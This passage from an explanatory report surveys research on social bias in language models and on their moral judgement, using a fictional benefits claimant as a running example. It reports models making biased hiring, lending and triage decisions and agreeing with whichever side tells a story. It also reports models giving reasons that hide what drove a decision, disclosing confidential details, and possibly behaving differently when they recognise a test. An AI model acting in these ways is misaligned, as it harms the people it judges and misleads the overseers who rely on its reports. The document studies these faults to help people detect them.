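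Retrieval can supply much of the recent, local and private information that a model lacks. Someone still has to choose the right rulebook and keep it up to date, which the SRA's fictional law firm failed to do. Some facts should also stay out of the system, or at least out of the task. Ms Dunn's depression ended up in a draft for her employer because every file was connected to the model.

### What the complaint can still mean

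The general complaint that language models lack professional knowledge is out of date for the best models. The evidence now goes against requiring review because "AI does not understand medicine", at least for written cases that include the important facts. The complaint may still be fair for small or old models, which many organisations use because they are cheap.

The claim holds up better when applied to judgement in open-ended work. Epoch's graders found that models chose poor methods, gave minor points too much space and relied on their first attempts. But Anthropic's best score at Epoch rose from 65% to about 82% between the October and November rounds, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, a regulator who wrote this weakness into a rule in October would already have needed to reconsider how much weight to give it.

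The shortcoming most likely to last is that a model lacks information nobody has given it. Even a perfect model would have this problem, as would a brilliant new employee on the first morning. It also changes who should review the model's work. Anthropic's policy calls for a qualified professional in high-risk fields, but a qualified lawyer from the neighbouring region might recognise the 10,000-euro limit in Ms Dunn's letter and approve it. A caseworker with no law degree who has handled carers' claims in Ms Dunn's region for a year would be more likely to stop it.

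## Paired-prompt experiments on social bias

Another fault in Ms Dunn's letter is that it describes her as "emotional and disorganised". Local experience would not help the caseworker with this fault, and the caseworker has no letter about a man with the same file for comparison. A paired-prompt test can supply one, along with many more such pairs.

### How the test works

The researcher starts with a case, such as a résumé and a job advertisement, and makes two copies that differ in one trait. Often only the name changes, for example from Emily to Lakisha. The model usually judges each copy in a separate conversation, so neither answer can influence the other. The researcher repeats this with many cases and names, then compares how often each group succeeds. Since the copies are otherwise identical, a consistent gap must come from the trait or from something else that the name suggests,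 such as social class.

Suppose a model shortlists 30% of résumés with men's names and 22% of the same résumés with women's names. The gap is 8 percentage points and the ratio is 22/30, or 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. To reach 0.80, the model would have to shortlist at least 24% of the résumés with women's names.

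The rule's legal future is uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that federal guidelines on unequal hiring outcomes violate the Constitution. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency responsible for them has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) reports that experts still advise employers to check for such gaps. In any case, regulators wrote the rule for real groups of applicants, whose qualifications may differ. In a paired test the qualifications are identical, so even a ratio of 0.95 shows unequal treatment if the gap is too consistent to be chance.

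Ratios and gaps can give very different impressions of the same result. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, who called back applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names. Because callbacks were rare, the two callback rates differed by only about 3 percentage points, but their ratio was 0.67. A lender that approves 95% of one group and 90% of another has an approval ratio of 0.95, which looks nearly equal, but it refuses the second group twice as often.

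To rule out chance, researchers look at the pairs in which the two copies of an application got different answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the US. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, only the applicant with the White-associated name succeeded 953 times, and only the one with the Black-associated name 443 times. If names made no difference, the split would be close to even. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points between the two groups' success rates.

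### Hiring tests that change the name

Of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine significantly favoured Black-associated names over White-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no measurable preference by race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a reversal between generations, but the older generation in their comparison consists of a single model.

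The preference for Black and female candidates can be much larger when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the bias appeared. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The largest gap in interview rates across all the models and prompts was 12 points.

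Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks asked the models to reason before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias persisted after they deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was responsible for its direction.

The results for newer models are more reassuring. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant racial difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points on a shortlisting rate of 56%. The ranking tests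 for lending and triage were less precise and could have missed a small penalty.

This result does not contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts with no company details and mostly switched off the models' reasoning. The five models they tested might still become biased in a realistic hiring system. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since, so the test covers recent models but not the latest.

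The form of the question can also create an apparent bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had models choose between two candidates. The selection ratio against candidates with Anglo backgrounds was 0.39, well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever candidate came first.

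Other models favour the candidate presented last. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four open models choose between stronger and weaker résumés. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer could reduce this problem by scoring each résumé separately or running every comparison in both orders.

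Roy and colleagues also tested Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes, and found no significant overall effect on scores, though individual scores could differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same IT résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In another case, a different model scored the surname from the disadvantaged group higher. A search through thousands of scores will turn up some large differences, so these examples are not evidence of caste bias. But an applicant who loses 23 points because of an irrelevant detail has a reasonable complaint even if the errors cancel out across groups.

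### The same words in another dialect

The way people write can reveal their background even when no name is given. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with tweets in standard American English. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and another beginning "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

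In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a text the defendant had produced. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another experiment, about first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with the dialect and 22.8% with standard English. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

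Real courts don't decide cases on the basis of a tweet, and the 12 model versions tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now obsolete. The more lasting finding is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant", when Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, but all negative, such as "lazy", when the prompts used African American English instead.

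*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found a similar contrast in 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models called someone with a Black-associated name hireable about 3 percentage points more often. Writing the same self-introduction in African American English lowered the hireable rate by about 30 points. Each effect had the same direction in all 19 models. An employer who tested only names would have concluded that these models slightly favoured Black applicants.

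The largest dialect gap, 77 points, was on whether a text had a professional tone, which arguably depends partly on how close the text comes to standard business English. That does not justify the result on intelligence, where 16 of the 19 models more often judged the standard-English writer intelligent even though the content was identical. The experiment's main weakness is its small set of texts, with the hireability result resting on 15 pairs of introductions. Törnberg also added the dialect features systematically, and real applicants may use them more sparingly.

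Comparing texts side by side can make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps in ratings between dialects grew when the models saw both tweets together, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that mentioning race explicitly produced more favourable answers. The results may differ because post-training may have concentrated on mentions of race rather than dialect.

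### Mortgages and emergency patients

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) kept the applicant the same and changed the neighbourhood. They took real US mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and paired each with a mostly White area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small open models.

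Three of the four models refused the version from the minority area significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to be buying in White areas. This put its approval rates at 45.3% and 66.0%, a ratio of 0.69. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, the same model had favoured Black-associated names by 3 points, more than any other model did. A model's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat a related trait in another.

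A fourth model, Mistral-7B, approved and refused the two versions at nearly equal rates. But when it refused both, it tended to give more reasons for refusing the version from the minority area. A lender that compared only approval rates would have missed this difference, which matters because applicants use the stated reasons to decide what to fix before they reapply.

The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents in the area, which a lender could leave out. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five far stronger models and found no significant lending bias when only the name changed. It is unclear whether those models would also show no significant bias when the neighbourhood changed.

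In medicine, bias can mean too much treatment as well as too little. For a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, changing the description of the patient but not the clinical details. Nine models gave more than 1.7 million answers, and recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for others. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

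Clinical guidelines did not justify these differences. However, doctors do not usually record a patient's income or sexuality in an emergency note, so mentioning them may have implied that they were relevant to the case. Ordinary records might produce smaller gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used only names, found no significant difference in triage, although they also tested newer models.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research and found that 15 of 16 studies of gender reported bias. Most of those studies used older models, and researchers may be less likely to publish a test that finds no bias. The direction of bias varies within a single model. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured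 patients but suggested that women needed less pain medication.

### Summaries of care records

In the experiment closest to Ms Dunn's case, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took real London social care records for 617 older people and made a male and a female version of each. Rickman removed records that would not make sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions.

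Summaries by Google's Gemma, a small open model from 2024, described men's health problems more directly than women's. The word "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had gone to hospital with a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had suffered a fall and "subsequent health complications". A council that allocates care by need might give the woman less care.

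Meta's Llama 3, a similar model from the same year, showed no significant difference on any of Rickman's measures. An organisation choosing between the two could have avoided the measured bias by running this test first. This result applies only to these short records, and other researchers have found gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia content.

The differences in Gemma's summaries came mainly from omissions. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a summary used a term that wasn't in the original record. Each sentence about the woman with "health complications" could pass a fact-check. BART, an older model in the study from 2019, showed a bias more like the one in Ms Dunn's letter. It used the word "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men.

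### Where the bias comes from

The most obvious source of bias is pretraining text from the web, which contains stereotypes, including parodies of African American English, but little genuine writing in the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, partly because filters for low-quality or offensive text disproportionately remove it.

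Post-training can add further bias. Developers often train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict which replies human raters will prefer, and use its scores to adjust the language model. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that reward models often give lower scores to text in African American English. If so, post-training will push the language model's replies towards standard English.

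Post-training also removes some biases more effectively than others. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained using human ratings. GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more positively, but its associations with the dialect did not measurably improve. Törnberg suggests that developers correct the biases that are easiest to notice. A lower score for Lakisha than for Emily is easy to spot, but a lower score for a sentence in dialect may look like a judgement about writing. This could explain why models now favour minority names and still penalise dialect, but it remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments varied a current model's post-training to see which biases changed.

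It also explains how a model can reject prejudice when a user asks about it and still produce biased decisions. Training that changes how a model answers a question about racial equality does not necessarily change how it scores a résumé, and the model can generate a score without applying the principles it states elsewhere.

The reasons a model gives are no better as a check. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either trait. A caseworker who asked the model why it had called Ms Dunn emotional would probably get a plausible answer about her file.

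### Instructions and other remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, which worked in simple prompts but failed in realistic ones. UCSF reports that in the medical study by Omar and colleagues, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. Kondapally and colleagues found that instructions usually reduced dialect bias, but that the results varied between runs and with the wording.

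Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions in their mortgage test, including one that explicitly told the models to disregard the neighbourhood. None reduced the gaps consistently, and some widened them. The instructions also increased the difference in how often models gave "Other" as a reason for refusal, the hardest reason for an applicant to contest.

Removing names helps only if nothing else reveals the trait. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with college affiliations, models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. *Beyond the Name* found that models could infer applicants' backgrounds from résumés without names. In Ms Dunn's case, the office could delete "Ms" and every "she", but her first name might remain in the doctor's letter.

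Developers can retrain a model to give both versions of a text the same score. Kondapally and colleagues did this with pairs of tweets and reduced the bias for some traits. The improvement did not carry over reliably to side-by-side comparisons.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal activity. They measured the average difference in that activity between prompts about Black and White people, and between prompts about men and women. While the model judged résumés, they set this part of its activity to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every realistic test, including the one with colleges. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a benefits office that rents a commercial product would have to ask the supplier to apply it.

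The office can at least test the product, perhaps by reusing the 300 closed cases on which it measured false statements, changing only the claimant's sex, and comparing both the recommendations and the wording. But 300 pairs would reveal only a large bias in the recommendations. If the two versions of a case got different recommendations as rarely as in GPT-3.5-turbo's hiring test, only about 17 pairs would differ and so show which sex the product favored. With a bias as strong as that model's, typically 12 of those pairs would favor one sex and 5 the other, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The office would need several thousand pairs, which software can generate easily if the supplier allows it.

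### Real decisions and the people a model replaces

A paired-prompt test measures what a model recommends, which may differ from what happens to the applicant. A lower score does no harm if the applicant still clears the cut-off, and a reviewer may correct a biased recommendation or adopt it. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Omar and colleagues planned to follow their simulated cases with hospital trials to measure the real effect.

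Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. The models described the request as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of answers when the candidates differed only in name, but in 2% when the researchers disguised the comparison by varying the candidates' qualifications. If models are more careful in obvious tests, simple experiments will understate bias in ordinary use. It remains unproven that they are more careful, because they also treated candidates equally when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

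Even a well-measured bias in a model does not show that a person would have been fairer. The best figures on human bias come from hiring. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which contacted applicants with White-associated names 2.1 percentage points more often. Gao and colleagues modelled their test on this experiment. By that measure, GPT-3.5-turbo was about as biased as the companies, and GPT-5.4-mini was much less biased. The comparison is rough, because a gap in percentage points depends on the overall callback rate, and a model that reads a short profile may select a far larger share of applicants than a company with one vacancy.

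There is less to compare for lending and benefits. Agarwal and colleagues knew the lenders' decisions, but their sample contained only refused applications, and each lender had seen the applicant in only one neighbourhood. Those records therefore don't show whether a loan officer would have treated the other version differently. Ms Dunn's office could test its own caseworkers by giving them the same paired files as the model, with each caseworker seeing only one version of each file.

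## Experiments on moral judgement

Almost everyone will call it a fault if a model treats a woman worse than a man with the same file. Many other moral questions have no agreed answer. For example, when a patient refuses a transfusion that would save her life, doctors who know all the facts may still disagree about what to do, so a researcher has no certain answer to grade a model's answer against.

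### Testing without an answer key

*What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, which examines the priorities behind models' clinical decisions, notes that conflicts between principles such as respecting a patient's wishes and protecting her health "often sharply divide reasonable physicians". Professional ethicists disagree too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a single ethicist. For each case, the ethicist scored how strongly four duties applied and chose the right response, and the program derived a rule that reproduced those choices. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its trainer would have said.

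Some researchers use agreement with ordinary people as the standard instead. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with people on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The preferences it measures include sparing people of high social status over those of low status, and fit people over unfit ones. If most people have these prejudices, a model that shares them gets a better score.

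Other tests check whether a judgement stays the same when only the wording changes, whether it changes when an important fact does, or whether experts approve of the reasons. These tests can reveal faults without settling which answer is right, but passing one doesn't prove good judgement, because a model could consistently recommend cruel options.

Many of these experiments also force a choice. When ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet declined to choose because they had no moral preferences, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a follow-up prompt asking them to pick one of the options. Forced answers are easy to count, but the same model might give more qualified advice in a letter.

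### Inaction and the wording of the question

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better result, the models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did.

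A preference for inaction may reflect a respectable moral view, since many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In a further experiment, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models, unlike the human participants, leaned towards answering "no" however the question was phrased, which is harder to defend. For example, a model with this tendency might answer "no" both when a caseworker asks whether to keep the sentence about Ms Dunn's depression in the letter and when the caseworker asks whether to remove it. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without post-training and concluded that post-training probably causes both tendencies.

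*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each dilemma in two versions. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end would ask in the first version and not object in the second. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second, so its answers are consistent only in having the driver do nothing.

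Across 218 dilemmas, the share in which a model answered "no" to both versions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. Gemini was also inconsistent in another 23%, where it answered "yes" to both versions. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, favouring the same outcome in both versions of 84% of the dilemmas.

These rates are probably higher than an office would see, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to reason from different moral theories. The eight models averaged 30% double noes on the selected dilemmas, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full set. The design also can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying no, because "no" always meant inaction.

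Most of the eight models were small or old. Lee and colleagues also tried five frontier models, which still gave double noes more often on the selected dilemmas than on random ones.

Asking a model to reason before answering, or to state a moral principle first, led it on average to answer "no" to both a question and its reversed wording less often, but to answer "yes" to both more often. Asking for a tentative answer, then arguments against it, then a final answer made the problem worse. Telling a model to reconsider its advice may therefore be no safer for a caseworker than accepting the first reply. Rewording the question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings is a better check because it can expose a contradiction.

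Models' moral judgements can also depend on the identity of the people in a dilemma. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, varying traits such as those protected by discrimination law, and found significant biases in every model. The direction of the biases depended on the model and the dilemma.

### Familiar answers to changed cases

In a well-known puzzle, a boy's father dies in a car crash that injures the boy, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Shelly Soffer and colleagues changed the puzzle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. The Brighter Side of News also describes this error in *AI fails at ethical reasoning in medical scenarios, study finds*.

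The researchers made a similar change to a standard case in medical ethics, in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the new version the parents had agreed to the transfusion, yet many models still recommended overriding their refusal, evidently because they were answering the standard case.

Soffer and colleagues asked seven models each question ten times (Mind Matters, 2025), so the errors were not isolated slips. But they chose puzzles likely to mislead a model, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary ethical questions. According to Mount Sinai, Soffer concluded that human oversight must "stay central" in patient care. The altered puzzles alone can't establish that, because a busy doctor who skims a familiar case might make the same mistake.

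*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found the same fault when medical questions departed from the textbook pattern. The fault may have become less common. In Kelly and colleagues' test, which did not cover ethics, the best models of late 2026 usually answered close variants of an easy question correctly.

Real files often differ from the usual pattern in a single line. For example, an employer who has to confirm a carer's hours may normally receive the whole assessment, but Ms Dunn gave the doctor's letter in confidence, and only a note on her file records this. A reviewer should look for such details and check that the draft responds to them.

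### Taking the side of whoever tells the story

People who describe a quarrel to a model usually give only their own side. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's judgement depends on who is telling the story. They collected 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers other users had judged not to be. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other party's point of view. In 48% of disputes on average, the 11 models tested told each party that they were not in the wrong. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

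In one dispute from this collection, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for a "much-needed night" with colleagues. A model that answers "not wrong" to both is agreeing with whoever asks.

Cheng and colleagues call this moral sycophancy, but flattery is only one possible cause. A model that judged 70% of storytellers "not wrong" at random would clear both sides in 49% of disputes (0.7 × 0.7). Some readers might also think neither the mother nor the teenager did much wrong. The forum has a verdict for disputes where neither side is at fault, but the test allowed only "wrong" or "not wrong".

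Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer asking about their own conduct. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's stayed at about two-thirds. A tendency to accept whichever account they read seems to explain these models' results better than a tendency to please the user.

The rewriting also introduced errors, and Alexis Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the person did wrong, "not wrong" is a fair answer. Restricting the test to faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, so bad rewrites explain some of the result but far from all of it.

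In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with 1,000 of these pairs. They compared the apps the public uses with the developer interface that companies and most researchers use. The figures are the share of disputes in which a model cleared both sides.

| Model | Public app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
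| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

The rate was roughly twice as high in the app for the three American models, and about half as high for DeepSeek. Klem and Peters could not identify the cause. Companies add hidden instructions to their apps, and some of these may encourage a warmer tone. An office that tests a model through the developer interface can't assume that staff will get the same judgements from the app. These four models are no longer the newest, so their rates may not apply to current products.

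Klem and Peters also measured subtler behaviour, such as softening deserved criticism, but those results are less reliable because GPT-4o did the marking. In a sample of replies where two human raters had agreed on a verdict, GPT-4o found softened criticism in 39%, while the humans had found it in only 20%. The table avoids this problem because it depends only on the models' one-word verdicts.

If Ms Dunn and her benefits office each described her claim to the same model, its answers could reassure them both. The office can test for this by having the model assess the file twice, once from a caseworker's summary and once from the claimant's statement.

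### Grading the reasons

*MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning behind moral judgements, because a judgement can be right for bad reasons and two opposite judgements can both be well reasoned. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 scenarios. A typical criterion requires the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests or weigh one consideration against another. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things that good reasoning should avoid, and a second expert reviewed every list.

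A language model then checked the reasoning of 14 models from 2025 against the lists of criteria for 500 of the scenarios. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful or illegal advice, 53% of those for identifying what was morally relevant, and 48% of those for weighing considerations against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models at mathematics, met 27% of the weighing criteria, while the open model Qwen3-235B met 65%. Scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge did not predict scores on this test.

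The lists are very demanding, so an average of 48% is better than it sounds. When experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning for 30 of the scenarios, it scored only 0.53 to 0.55 overall, where 1 means meeting every criterion perfectly. Scores fell in this range whichever conclusion the experts argued for, which is good evidence that the lists reward reasoning rather than a particular verdict.

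Length is another problem, because a model that writes more has more chances to mention the items on the list. In several model families, the smaller models beat the largest one, apparently because they spelled out more of their steps. *MoReBench* also mainly graded the reasoning that models produce before they answer, and commercial models usually provide only a summary of it. A caseworker sees the final letter, which may omit considerations that appear in the reasoning.

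Missing considerations are a more serious problem for human review than weak arguments, because omissions are harder to notice. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients.

Even so, these scenarios make the moral problem fairly obvious. The request to draft Ms Dunn's letter does not mention ethics, and the model has to leave out her depression without being told to. In a 2023 experiment, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the situations where people would have withheld it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but an office could easily repeat the experiment with the product it uses by putting a confidential detail in each of several hundred files and counting how many letters disclose it.

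### Advice that people prefer to an ethicist's

People nevertheless rate models' moral advice highly. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate replies to dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. Participants judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result. In that study, 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations higher than people's on almost every measure, without knowing which were GPT-4's.

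These ratings are evidence against the claim that models' moral advice is obviously poor. Appiah is a distinguished philosopher, and people often choose human advisers in a similar way, by whether their advice seems thoughtful. But the ratings measure how good advice seems to someone reading it once. In 40% of the ELEPHANT disputes, GPT-4o told both parties they were not at fault. A reader who sees only its kind, well-argued reply to the teenager cannot tell whether it would have reassured the mother too.

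Post-training rewards replies that people prefer, so high ratings partly reflect this training and are weaker evidence of sound judgement. Cheng and colleagues examined human preference datasets that developers use in post-training. Among replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones validated the user's feelings or views, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but models are trained on a large number of these examples.

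Style can also influence the ratings. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* compared GPT-4 with Appiah and gave the model one of his replies to imitate, so that differences in writing would not decide which advice seemed more useful. This made the comparison fairer, but it also shows how easily a model can adopt an expert's manner.

Persuasive moral advice from a language model makes human review harder. A caseworker can look up a cited regulation but has to judge for themselves whether refusing an applicant is fair, and reading the model's argument may change their mind. In a 2023 study by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice swayed participants even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them. Caseworkers who reach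 a provisional view before reading the model's draft at least have something to compare it with.

### Whether good answers are enough

Some philosophers would object that a model has no moral understanding, however well it scores. Alison Hills argued in 2009, in work that was not about AI, that people who understand why an act is wrong can explain the reasons in their own words and reach the right conclusion when the reasons change. On her account, someone who merely repeats a reliable adviser's verdict may know that the act is wrong but does not understand why.

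If understanding consists of these abilities, experiments can test whether models have it. One model recommended overriding the parents' refusal when they had not refused, so it lacked the ability in that case. If a future model handled altered cases as well as a thoughtful person does, it would have the ability, and the objection would no longer apply.

The objector can reply that understanding also requires experience, and that a model cannot grasp what the letter means to Ms Dunn because it has never been ashamed of an illness or afraid of losing an income. Test scores cannot refute this claim, because it is not about what the model writes. But to justify checking drafts, the objector must also show that lack of experience leads to worse letters, which tests should be able to detect. Without such a difference, the model may deserve no moral credit for a considerate letter, but that does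 not make the letter less considerate.

The opposite view is that only performance matters. In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral Turing test, in which a judge compares a machine's answers to moral questions with a person's, without knowing which is which. A merit of this view is that it treats people and programs alike, since an employer can assess a caseworker's judgement only from what the caseworker says and does.

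The weakness of judging models by performance alone is that the verdict depends on the test. GPT-4o did well when people rated single replies and much worse when researchers compared the replies it gave to each side of a dispute. A defender can convincingly answer that this is a reason to use more tests, including altered cases, reversed questions and records of past decisions, but that sets a much higher standard than whether people prefer a model's replies to a newspaper column. Where competent ethicists disagree, even these tests can establish only that a model's reasons are defensible, not that its conclusion is correct. The claim that only performance matters is also a philosophical one, although performance itself can be measured.

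A third position is that some decisions need a person who can answer for them by giving reasons, listening to objections, and apologising or changing course. Cheng and colleagues note that a friend who advises on a quarrel must consider the consequences for everyone in their circle, while a model has no such ties. The obvious objection is that people often answer for decisions they did not make, as a government minister does for decisions made in their department.

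The best reply is that the minister can find out why the department acted as it did. This is harder with a model, because its stated reasons can omit what changed the decision, as in Karvonen and Marks' hiring experiment. A caseworker who has weighed the file can give Ms Dunn their own reasons, but one who passes on a model's explanation may be giving her reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. Better methods of examining models could weaken this reply. No improvement in models' scores would refute the underlying demand for a person who can answer for the decision, because that demand is a moral claim.

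*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a proposal that avoids some of this dispute by having artificial advisers help people reflect instead of giving verdicts. In the benefits office, the model would list the considerations and the caseworker would decide. The caseworker would still have to look beyond the list, because the models in *MoReBench* met only about half the criteria for identifying what was morally relevant. A list that left out confidentiality could do more harm than no list if the caseworker assumed the list was complete.

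## Errors recorded in courts, science, consultancy and news

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the tasks and looked for specific faults. Errors in real work come to light when a reader notices them in a filed or published text.

### The court databases

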